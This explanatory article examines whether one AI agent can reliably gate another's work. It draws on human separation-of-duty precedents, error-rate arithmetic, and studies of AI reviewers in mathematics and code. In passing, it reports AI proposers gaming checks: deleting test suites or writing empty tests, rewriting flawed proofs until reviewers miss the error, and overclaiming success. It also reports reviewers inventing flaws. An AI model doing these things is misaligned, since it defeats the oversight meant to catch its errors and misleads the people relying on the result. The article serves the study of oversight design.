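# Separating Proposer and Reviewer Agents: Can One AI Agent Reliably Gate Another's Work?

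## What does separating proposer and reviewer mean?

Proposer–reviewer separation means that one AI agent produces a piece of work and another judges it before it takes effect. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, so it can run programs, edit files or send messages as well as write text. The arrangement is borrowed from a long-standing office practice in which one employee prepares a payment and another signs it.

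A software team might use two agents to fix bugs without requiring a person to look at the changes. The first agent receives a bug report, finds the faulty function and writes a change to the code. The second compares the change with the bug report, perhaps runs the tests, and accepts or rejects it. If it accepts, the repository merges the change into the main branch, the copy of the code from which the team builds its product. Otherwise, the main branch stays as it was.

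The proposer is the agent that writes the change (research papers also call it the generator, executor, author or worker). The reviewer is the agent that judges the change, which other papers call the critic or verifier. The gate is the step that work must pass before it takes effect, which here is the repository's merge rule. If the proposer can merge its own change regardless of the reviewer's verdict, the review is only advisory and the team has no gate.

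Zhou and Zhang (2026) make this distinction in computer security terms in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of ways to keep agents within their permissions. They define an approval as an explicit confirmation from a user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or widens what the agent may do. They treat approval as separate from which tools the agent has. For example, a proposer with a merge command is able to merge but does not necessarily have permission to do so.

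### The powers a reviewer can hold

Reviewers in different systems hold quite different powers over the work in front of them:

- Advise. The reviewer attaches comments, and the proposer decides what to do with them. The change can merge over an objection.
- Reject and send back. The change returns to the proposer with reasons, the proposer revises it, and the reviewer looks again. Somebody has to decide in advance how many rounds to allow and what happens when they run out.
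- Block. A rejection is final for that change. Nothing merges, even if the bug stays unfixed.
- Replace. The reviewer writes its own version, which goes forward in place of the proposer's. Unless someone reviews that version too, it reaches the main branch with only its author having checked it.
- Escalate. The reviewer hands the decision to a person.

Many designs mix these powers, for instance by sending a change back twice and then escalating. Which power a reviewer should have is disputed, and the answer depends partly on two quantities separate from how well the reviewer spots errors. Uptake is whether a reviewer's objection changes the final result. An advisory reviewer can find every bug and still have no uptake because the proposer ignores or misunderstands the comments. Damage occurs when review turns a correct answer into a wrong one, as when a proposer accepts a mistaken objection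 and breaks a working function.

### Human precedents

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored data. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one, because the keys can be given to different programs, organizations or people. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open the lock. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. Since programs can hold the keys, the principle doesn't require two humans, but it does require that the keys be kept separate.

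In a 1987 comparison of commercial and military security policy, David Clark and David Wilson described the bookkeeper's version, which they called separation of duty. A company splits a transaction into parts and gives each part to a different person. For a purchase, one employee authorizes the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice and another authorizes payment. A buyer who makes up an order then needs a colleague in the warehouse to record a false delivery. Clark and Wilson accepted that the method fails if the employees collude.

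In two-person approval, both people take part in the same act. Its purpose in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is to prevent anyone working alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon or doing anything unauthorized to it. This covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage, and both matter for AI agents.

The practice is much older than nuclear weapons. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces it back at least to 1855, when a British railway company sent gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks. The company kept one key in London and the other at the port of Folkestone, so that nobody on the train could open the safes. Thieves stole the gold anyway by copying both keys. An insider supplied a wax impression of the London key, and the ringleader took an impression of the Folkestone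 key, which was in a cupboard that a railway employee had left unlocked.

Later rules require more than the second person's presence. Pedersen notes that the Air Force came to require everyone in a restricted zone to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized act, a condition he did not find in a Navy-sponsored report of 1979. *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* on myctrl.tools, a copy of an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, covers changes to computer systems. It describes two people who have the expertise to tell whether a change is correct and who are accountable for it, and it suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

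Human versions of this separation assume that the proposer and reviewer are different people with different interests and credentials, and the stricter ones also require competence and accountability. How many of these assumptions still hold when the proposer and reviewer are two copies of one model, started with different instructions?

Separate credentials are the easiest part to supply. Zhou and Zhang point out that tasks sharing a model can still have different identities and permissions, so an engineer can let the proposer write to a working branch and let only the reviewer merge. If both agents run under one account, they have the same permissions, and the proposer can merge its own work.

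Distinct interests are much harder to reproduce. When casinos count cash, the observers come from unrelated parts of the organization, and Pedersen reports that they often include a cashier and a member of the state gaming commission. The commission's representative has no reason to cover for the cashier. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that designers can translate separation of duties into independent approval for agents, but that much of what restrains people has no straightforward software equivalent. Agents do not respond to career or reputational incentives or face penalties as employees do. This is an argument about institutions that Shajari did not test by experiment, but it seems right within those limits. Instructing the reviewing copy to be sceptical may change what it looks for, but does not give it a stake in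 the result.

When the proposer and reviewer are copies of the same model, the assumption that they are two distinct parties is only partly true. Each copy can work from its own context, meaning the text in front of it, so the reviewer doesn't have to see the reasoning that misled the proposer. But both copies had the same training, so they may make correlated errors, which are mistakes that two models make together more often than independent models would. Using a different model for the reviewer may help, but how much it helps has to be measured.

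One current software-security standard does not count an AI reviewer as a second party. SLSA's *Source*, part of a framework for judging how far users can trust the origin of software, has four levels. The highest requires two different trusted persons, who are by definition human, to agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. On a plain reading, a change that an AI agent uploads therefore needs two human reviewers, and the pipeline described above has none.

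The standard provides for automation through the "trusted robot", whose identity and code no party can influence alone. An organization may exempt such a robot from two-party review, as it might for Dependabot, a bot that proposes updates to a project's software dependencies. The exemption lets the robot merge without the usual approvals, but it does not make the robot one of the two approvers. The definition also does not cover the text that a language model reads while it works, through which a proposer can influence a reviewer.

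### Error rates and the base rate

A reviewer's false-accept rate is the share of wrong work that it passes, and its false-rejection rate is the share of correct work that it turns down. How much of the accepted work is correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the proposer's work that is correct before any review. Measuring these rates requires a separate way to establish which work was correct, such as a set of tests that neither agent has seen.

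A reviewer that passes 90% of correct work and 30% of wrong work has a false-rejection rate of 10% and a false-accept rate of 30%. If it reviews 100 code changes, 50 of them correct, it passes 45 correct changes and 15 wrong ones. So 60 changes merge, and 75% of them are correct.

If the same reviewer checks 100 changes from a weaker proposer, or from the same proposer on much harder bugs, and only 10 are correct, it passes 9 correct changes and 27 wrong ones. Of the 36 changes that merge, 25% are correct. The table adds a strong proposer for comparison.

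| Correct among 100 proposals | Correct, passed | Wrong, passed | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Share of passed work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 81 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 96% |
| 50 | 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 75% |
| 10 | 9 | 27 | 1 | 63 | 25% |

The reviewer behaves the same way in every row. It is a useful gate when half the proposals are correct, but when only a tenth are, it is a poor gate for a team that means to trust whatever merges. With the strong proposer, the reviewer stops 7 wrong changes but also rejects 9 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. Whether the gate is worth using then depends on how much worse a bad merge is than a lost fix.

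In general, write *b* for the base rate, *a* for the false-accept rate and *r* for the false-rejection rate. The share of passed work that is right is then

*b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)*a*].

The same relation is easier to use in odds. Approval multiplies the odds that a piece of work is correct by (1 − *r*)/*a*, which for this reviewer is 0.9/0.3, or 3. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, a 75% chance that the work is correct, and odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a 25% chance.

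The same calculation can be reversed to find the false-accept rate a reviewer needs. Suppose the team wants 95% of merged changes to be right, which means odds of 19 to 1, and will tolerate the same 10% false-rejection rate. The reviewer then needs a false-accept rate of about 4.7% if proposed changes have even odds of being right, or about 0.5% (roughly one in 190 wrong changes) if the odds are 1 to 9.

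Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, obscures most of this effect. The example reviewer gives the correct verdict on 80 of the 100 changes when half of the changes are correct and on 72 when a tenth are, but the share of good work among the merges falls from 75% to 25%. In the second batch, a reviewer that rejected everything would be 90% accurate and merge nothing. Accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers is therefore little help in judging a gate unless one also knows the base rate of correct work where the gate will be used.

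The example is optimistic in one respect, because it holds the reviewer's error rates fixed while the base rate changes. Harder tasks lower the base rate of correct answers and may well make wrong answers harder to recognize too. The false-accept rate would then rise just as more of the answers under review are wrong.

### What "reliable" means

A gate is reliable if it passes few wrong items, blocks few correct ones, and lets nothing take effect without review. The acceptable error rates depend on the work. A team can revert a bad merge in minutes, but recalling a payment or a leaked document is harder. Error rates cover only the items the reviewer sees, so a team also needs to look for ways to bypass the review.

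The most obvious way for a proposer to bypass review is to use a credential that lets it merge directly. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, addresses this by requiring the system to check every access for authority and designers to be suspicious of any remembered result of an earlier check. A proposer can also bypass review, less obviously, by editing a change after it has been approved. SLSA prevents this by tying approval to the final revision, so that any edit made during review needs review too, and to a specific context, such as one branch of one repository.

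An approval can also become outdated even when the work hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when new evidence about the agent or its market leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit. A worker that treats the queued order as already approved will execute it under authority that no longer exists. Shajari proposes stamping each authorization with a version number and having the last checkpoint before the trade reject outdated versions.

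A reviewer may crash or run out of time before returning a verdict. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of fail-safe defaults, access is denied by default, so a missing verdict counts as a rejection. This is the safe choice only where delay is harmless. The U.S. Air Force instruction allows a departure from two-person control when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon, and myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* tells organizations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety needs an immediate response. An emergency override skips the review, so the gate's designer has to decide who can use it and ensure that the proposer can't.

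## Is checking work easier than doing it?

The main argument for a reviewing agent is that rejecting bad work is easier than producing good work. One wrong step invalidates a proof, so a reader who could never have written the proof may still be able to reject it by noticing that a step divides by zero. If this is generally true, a reviewer no more capable than the proposer can still make a system more reliable.

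Some work is far harder to do than to check. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be infeasible, but anyone with a computer can confirm them by multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) gives this as an example of "verification asymmetry", along with convex optimization, where a solver can attach a certificate showing that no better solution exists. In both cases, the proposer provides something that makes the work easy to check.

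The argument supports rejecting work better than it supports accepting it. One flaw is enough to reject a proof, but to accept it the reviewer has to be satisfied with every step, which is much closer to the proposer's job. A longer proof gives the reviewer more chances to object wrongly, just as it gives the proposer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the proposer gets each one right 97% of the time, independently. About 54% of its proofs are then correct. A reviewer that wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will still reject about 18% of those correct proofs.

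### What the reviewer can check against

Sometimes a program can do the checking, and then the reviewer's ability hardly matters. Lean, for example, is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written in its own formal language. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, describes proof assistants as sound, meaning they do not pass an invalid proof, and deterministic, meaning they give the same proof the same verdict every time. The survey puts FunSearch in the same category. In FunSearch, a language model proposes programs, and an evaluator runs each one to see whether it works.

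The value of a check depends on what it tests. Miranda (2026), in *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research*, points out that Lean cannot check whether a theorem's formal statement captures the intended mathematics. Test suites have the same weakness. A coding model can write a test that asserts only that true is true, or delete the test suite so that the build passes. Miranda, who builds tools for Lean, gives no figures for how often this happens. A fairly clear remedy for the test-suite problem is to prevent the proposer from editing the tests it has to pass.

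In other work the reviewer has a reference or a specification. With a reference, such as a known answer, the reviewer only has to compare. A specification, such as the bug report in the code-repair example, describes what the work must achieve, and the reviewer has to judge whether it does. A system can also combine the two kinds of check. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a coding agent cannot mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewing agent has accepted both the code and the expected values in the tests. The reviewing agent's check guards against empty tests, but it relies on a model's judgement.

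The remaining case is work that a reviewer can judge only by reading, such as a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Checking this work can be as hard as doing it. Zhou and colleagues found that models asked to check an answer tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On harder problems their own solutions are more often wrong, so they reject correct work. Of the false rejections on the hard problems, 39.1% contained a mistake in the model's own solution.

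### Early studies of critique and self-correction

Researchers were testing language models as critics well before agents were common. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticize summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed.

The study also compared how well a model produces good answers, recognizes flaws and explains them. It measured production by the average quality of a single answer. For recognition, the model generated several answers, and a discriminator, a model trained to judge them, picked the one it judged best. For explanation, the study picked the answer that drew the least severe critique. If the discriminator's picks are better than the average answer, the model can recognize flaws that it doesn't avoid. If the picks based on critiques are worse than the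 discriminator's, the model also recognizes flaws that it doesn't put into words.

Saunders and colleagues warned that this comparison was uneven, because a human checked whether each critique was valid, while the discriminator had no such help. Their measurements still suggested that large models could detect flaws that they did not put into words. This is a practical problem for a gate, because a bare rejection may well be right but gives neither the proposer nor a human supervisor anything to examine.

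In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review and revise their own answers to reasoning questions without any outside information about whether those answers were right. Accuracy did not improve and often fell. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the known answer to decide when the model should stop revising, but that answer isn't available where a gate is needed.

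In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (2023), Gladys Tyen and colleagues tested finding an error separately from fixing it. They gave models step-by-step solutions to fairly simple puzzles and asked them to identify the first wrong step. The models did this poorly, but they could often fix a solution once they were told where the error was. This counts against the idea that checking is the easy part, because a reviewer's job is to locate the error.

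OpenAI's CriticGPT study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by Nat McAleese and colleagues, was more encouraging. The researchers trained a model as a critic, using code in which contractors had inserted bugs and described them. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported problems that weren't there, but people working with the critic made fewer false reports than the critic alone. The study does not really conflict with Huang's, whose models had only a prompt telling them to look again, because training can make a useful critic of a model that is a poor one by default.

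### What reasoning models changed

All four studies used models from before the spread of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. The usual training method rewards a correct final answer, even if the model reached it through bad reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method brought models close to the maximum score in contests that ask for a number, but left them poor at judging proofs. They often declared a proof valid even when it contained obvious logical flaws.

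Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek therefore trained a reviewer directly. Mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The reviewer wrote an analysis of each proof and predicted its score. The closer the prediction was to the experts' score, the larger the reviewer's reward.

The reviewer could still earn the full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing flaws to justify it. DeepSeek therefore trained a second reviewer, a "meta-verifier", to judge whether the reported flaws existed and warranted the score. After DeepSeek added this judgement to the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same.

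The same work has some of the clearest evidence for separating the roles. When DeepSeek's researchers asked the proposer to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate reviewer easily found flaws. The reviewer had also had special training, so separation may not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek later trained the proposer to assess its own proofs, with honest self-assessment making up about a quarter of the weight in its reward. After that, the proposer could pick out its better proofs, as judged by the separate reviewer.

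For the hardest contest problems, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. It kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the top-scoring proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On most of the other problems, the model had identified real defects in its own proofs.

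This record is much better than the early self-correction studies suggested. But contest problems have known solutions, and the results are scores per contest, which don't show how many wrong proofs passed all 64 checks.

### How much approved mathematics was wrong?

Open research problems are a harder test because nobody has an answer to compare against. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that drafts a solution in ordinary mathematical language, passes it to a verifier and revises it. In December 2025, its developers ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. For 212 of them, Aletheia returned an answer that its verifier marked as potentially correct.

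Human mathematicians then graded the answers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 were too ambiguous to mark. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The other 13 (6.5% of the 200) correctly answered the question he meant.

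The verifier was unusable as a gate because more than two-thirds of the answers it passed were wrong. It was still quite useful for deciding what humans should read first, since it cut the number of answers to review by 70%. But even if it discarded no correct answers, it can't have raised the share of correct ones by more than a factor of 3.3 (700 divided by 212).

Nobody reports having graded the other 488 problems, so the exact false-accept rate is unknown, but it is at least about 22%. That would be the rate if Aletheia had failed on all 488, because the verifier would have passed 137 of 625 failures. If Aletheia had solved some of them, there would be fewer failures in total and the rate would be higher. This estimate counts one result per problem and ignores drafts that the verifier rejected along the way. Even at 22%, most of what passed was wrong, because so few of Aletheia's solutions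 to these problems were correct.

Requiring formal proofs would have caught many of the 137 flawed answers but none of the 50 misreadings. On problem Erdős-75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that the database had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then found that Erdős's own wording was flawed. Feng and colleagues add that Lean covers only a tiny part of the research literature, so the requirement also limits the results a proposer can draw on.

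Checking that an answer was correct did not show whether it was new, either. Before publication, the team and outside experts found earlier work that reduced the count of new solutions found without human help from nine to five. The March 2026 revision of the main Aletheia paper reports four.

Newer versions of Aletheia did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level questions that had come up in mathematicians' own work. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions with different underlying models. Both answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. A separate AI reviewer also checked every answer before release, with instructions to mark a solution "correct" only if it was flawless and needed no changes. The table compares those verdicts with the experts' opinions.

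| Problem | Version A, AI review | Version A, experts | Version B, AI review | Version B, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Fixable, then revised | Correct | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Fixable, then revised | Critically flawed | Correct | Correct |
| 8 | Correct | Inadequate | Correct | Correct, 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
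| 10 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Experts rejected three of the 12 answers and disagreed about another. The AI reviewer had given two of the three its top mark. It had judged the third, version A's answer to problem 7, to be fixable. The system revised that answer, but the revision still relied on a rule about Euler characteristics (a number that describes a shape) without the finiteness conditions the rule needs. The AI reviewer rejected one other answer outright, version B's attempt at problem 3.

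Some of the fall from 68.5% wrong to 25% is probably progress. But the developers had changed the underlying models and the surrounding system together, and the FirstProof questions, unlike the Erdős ones, all had solutions already known to the people who posed them. If more of the proposed solutions were correct, the error rate would fall even with the same reviewer. The sample is also tiny, and Aletheia's own team ran the evaluation, with some graders partly affiliated with Google.

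The AI co-mathematician marks a report as finished only after several reviewing agents have all approved it. Zheng and colleagues describe a failure they call "reviewer-pleasing bias", in which a proposer that cannot repair a flawed argument sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewers can no longer detect the error. Humans also find such arguments hard to untangle. Zheng and colleagues call this failure relatively rare but don't say how many approved reports were wrong.

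The AI co-mathematician reportedly solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The underlying model scored 19%. On a separate in-house problem, reviewers spotted logical errors similar to those that other models had made, and the system corrected them. Review seems to have helped, but the system also had literature search, parallel lines of work and far more computing time, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the reviewers' contribution.

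One of the system's best results came from a proof that a reviewing agent had rejected. The mathematician Marc Lackenby had given the system an open problem in group theory, and the reviewer found a gap in the proposed proof. Lackenby read the proof and the objection, thought the strategy very clever, and realized he knew how to fill the gap. If the gate had simply discarded the failed proof, most of a solution would have been lost. The reviewer's objection was valuable because it was specific and an expert read it.

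In some systems, a reviewer agent reads the work only to decide whether it is worth checking mechanically. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), one agent writes an informal proof and another reviews it. A proof that passes is treated as a candidate, which another agent translates into Lean, filling any gaps. In this design, a flawed proof that the reviewer accepts wastes time but isn't published as a theorem.

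OpenAI has published mathematics both with and without formal verification. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the company released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate. It also released 722 manuscripts, drawn from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Nobody knows how many of the unverified ones are wrong, but the Erdős results are a reason not to assume that few are.

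### Stronger proposers and harder problems

A better proposer makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to find. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 models, using each as both proposer and reviewer on more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The problems had known answers, which the reviewers did not see. To compare proposers fairly, they measured error detection only on problems that every proposer had got wrong at least once.

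In mathematics, a reviewer built on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a small Llama model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The same reviewer's false-accept rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%. At 32%, an approval can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most about 3. At 83%, the maximum is 1.2, so the team learns almost nothing from an approval.

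The pattern held across all three subjects and nearly all the reviewers. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the kind of mistake each proposer makes. Weak models contradict themselves or make surface errors, while strong models more often miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that omission to a wrong answer. An automated count supports this explanation, finding fewer surface errors in the stronger models' work.

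A team may still prefer the stronger proposer, since more of its work is right before review, but reviewing that work helps less. On a set of 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. After OpenAI's GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points because the weaker model's errors were easier to remove.

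When the proposer was strong, using a stronger reviewer helped little. GPT-4o had little advantage over a reviewer with only 7 billion parameters, because both missed most of the errors. None of these models is near the frontier in 2026, so the specific rates are out of date. Zhou and colleagues also saw the trend when they tested reasoning models, although longer reasoning improved reviewing. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but were also better at criticizing their own answers on most tasks.

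Zhou and colleagues found that harder problems weaken review in a different way, by making reviewers worse at recognizing correct answers. They found no consistent relation between difficulty and the share of wrong answers that reviewers caught. A gate therefore tends to block a larger share of correct work on hard problems, where there is less correct work to begin with. More capable reviewers did not solve this. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the two success rates (correct work passed and wrong work rejected) levelled off at around 65% as reviewers became more capable, compared with 50% for random guessing.

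DeepSeek keeps retraining the reviewer on the proposer's latest work. Its system reviews each new proof many times and has the meta-verifier check any reported flaws. It labels a proof as flawed if the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports, and as correct if no check confirms a flaw. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The process can teach a reviewer to catch more reliably the errors it now catches only occasionally, but a proof with an error it never catches goes into the training data as an example of a correct proof.

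## Does a rejection lead to better work?

A rejection may not improve the work, because the proposer can ignore the objection or replace one bug with another. A team that counts only the errors its reviewer catches therefore doesn't know whether review improves the code it merges.

### What can follow a rejection

When a reviewer rejects an answer and sends it back for revision, there are four possible outcomes:

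- Repair. A wrong answer becomes right.
- Damage. A right answer becomes wrong.
- Miscorrection. A wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer.
- No change. The proposer returns the same answer, which is a missed chance if the answer was wrong and harmless if it was right.

Only repair and damage change the number of right answers. As before, let *b* be the base rate, *a* the false-accept rate and *r* the false-rejection rate. Let *p* be the share of rejected wrong answers that the proposer repairs, and *d* the share of rejected right answers that it damages. The accuracy after one round of review is then

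*b*(1 − *rd*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)*p*.

The first term counts right answers that survive review, and the second counts wrong answers that the reviewer catches and the proposer repairs. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for the error rate. It also points out that if the proposer never learned an obscure fact, *p* is close to zero unless the reviewer supplies the fact. When *p* is close to zero, even a reviewer that catches every error adds almost nothing.

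### A pilot with three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted all four outcomes on 100 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. The proposer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted each problem once, and every reviewer saw the same solution without the correct answer. After a rejection, the proposer revised its solution once, and a program compared the final number with the correct answer.

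One reviewer was the same model as the proposer. Another was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized OpenAI model from a different family. The weak reviewer was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself. Without review, 52 of the 100 answers were right.

| | Same model | Other family | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
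| Right answers rejected, of 52 | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| No change, answer wrong | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| No change, answer right | 15 | 1 | 0 |

The reviewer that caught the most errors did not lead to the most right answers. Self-review needed 6.6 rejections for each repair, while the reviewer from the other family needed 2.3. The 12-point gain with the other family is statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the 6-point gain from self-review is not (p = 0.146). The difference between the two gains is not significant either, so the pilot doesn't establish that the other family gives higher accuracy than self-review. It does show quite clearly that the two reviewers reject different answers. Of the 52 right answers, self-review rejected 17 that the other reviewer accepted, and the other reviewer rejected none that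 self-review accepted.

The difference in repair skill is less certain. When the proposer changed its answer, the new answer was right 26% of the time after self-review and 50% of the time after the other family's review. The sample is small, so this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096). Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability more clearly affects which answers it rejects than how well the proposer repairs them.

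The pilot can't really separate the effect of capability from that of model family, because the best reviewer differed from the proposer in both. A model from another family may also make different mistakes, which is a separate reason to use one. Tanveer doesn't report how many of the problems gpt-oss-20b solves alone, so some of the gain may come from the reviewer being better at mathematics and supplying its own answers. Zhang and Shrestha (2026) found such a case in a larger study, *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*. When the small model Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics and wrote the final answer, accuracy rose by 33.2 percentage points over Llama's own, but Qwen3-8B working alone scored another 6.4 points higher.

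Tanveer's pilot also had no condition in which the proposer received a bare rejection, so a second attempt without any critique might have produced some of the repairs. The pilot used only one proposer, one reviewer prompt and one round of revision. All the answers were plain numbers, which made grading exact but excluded proofs. To stay within a provider's rate limit, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they could not see the early steps of long solutions. Even with the shortened solutions, 16% of the other family's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so that reviewer may well catch more than 56% of errors when it has room to finish its reviews.

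### Why self-review did so little harm

Self-review rejected 18 correct answers. The proposer returned the same answer in 15 of those cases and changed to a wrong answer in the other three.

One of the three was a geometry problem whose answer was 17. The reviewer used the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of a triangle, to argue that the count had to be smaller. The proposer accepted the argument and changed its answer to 7.

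If the proposer had given in to all 18 false rejections and got each one wrong, accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% without any review. Three cases are too few to predict that this would happen. But they show why a low damage rate is poor evidence of a good reviewer, since a proposer that resists false rejections can limit the damage from a bad one. A team that switched to a more compliant proposer might see more damage with the same reviewer.

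Self-review could also become harmful if the proposer improved, because there would be fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to damage. With the pilot's rates (*p* = 22% and *d* = 17%), the formula predicts that self-review lowers accuracy once the proposer is right more than about 76% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because it depends on the three damaged answers and assumes that every rate stays the same.

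### How weak can a reviewer be?

The weak reviewer rejected two of the 100 solutions. Both were wrong, and the proposer left both unchanged. Review therefore had no effect on accuracy, but it doubled average usage from 668 to 1,353 tokens per problem (tokens are the short pieces of text that providers charge for). On one problem whose correct answer was 133, the reviewer approved an answer of 6 and confidently repeated the proposer's reasoning.

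Tanveer calls this a capability floor, a level below which a reviewer changes nothing. The evidence comes from one model with one prompt. The same model mostly returned empty text when given an earlier, longer prompt, so the floor depends partly on how the reviewer receives the work.

A reviewer too weak to help is harmless only if it can't change the answer itself. Zhang and Shrestha tested 48 pairs of models from a set of 12 open models of very different sizes, on mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. The reviewer wrote the final answer. When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one, the result was significantly worse than the stronger model alone in 22 pairs and better in only 8. Accuracy fell significantly in 10 of the 13 pairs whose scores differed by at least 14 points, compared with 12 of the 35 closer pairs. In the worst case they report, a 3-billion-parameter model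 reviewed Qwen3-8B's code and lowered its accuracy by 12 points.

### Correct objections that change nothing

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, studied uptake on a much larger scale, with 4,181 Omni-MATH problems. They compared two ways of organizing copies of one model, gpt-oss-120b. In the pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, a proposer wrote an answer, and a reviewer approved it for submission or sent it back. In the open discussion, three peers criticized a shared answer that any of them could revise and all three had to approve before submission. Both systems could try again after a failed submission, with feedback from an evaluator that knew the correct answer.

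The discussion solved 89.2% of the problems, the pipeline 85.2%, and a single agent with repeated attempts 78.8%. The discussion also led on first submissions, 78.6% to 72.8%, so the evaluator's feedback doesn't explain its advantage.

When the pipeline's reviewer objected, the answer was wrong 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for objections in the discussion. But a correct objection changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the discussion. In one case, the pipeline's reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the system submitted the old one.

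The table shows what happened to first drafts within an attempt, before the evaluator gave a verdict.

| First draft | After review | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Repaired | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Wrong | Changed but still wrong | 40.2% | 48.1% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 48.8% | 26.2% |
| Right | Damaged | 3.5% | 6.5% |

Yang and colleagues classify all the unchanged wrong drafts as neglect, but the reviewer had approved some of them. The pipeline's reviewer missed about 25% of errors, and the discussion missed about 13%. The discussion was therefore better at detecting errors as well as at acting on objections, although a larger share of its objections were false. Its looser control also made it more likely to abandon a right answer after a false objection. It kept the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 92% for the pipeline.

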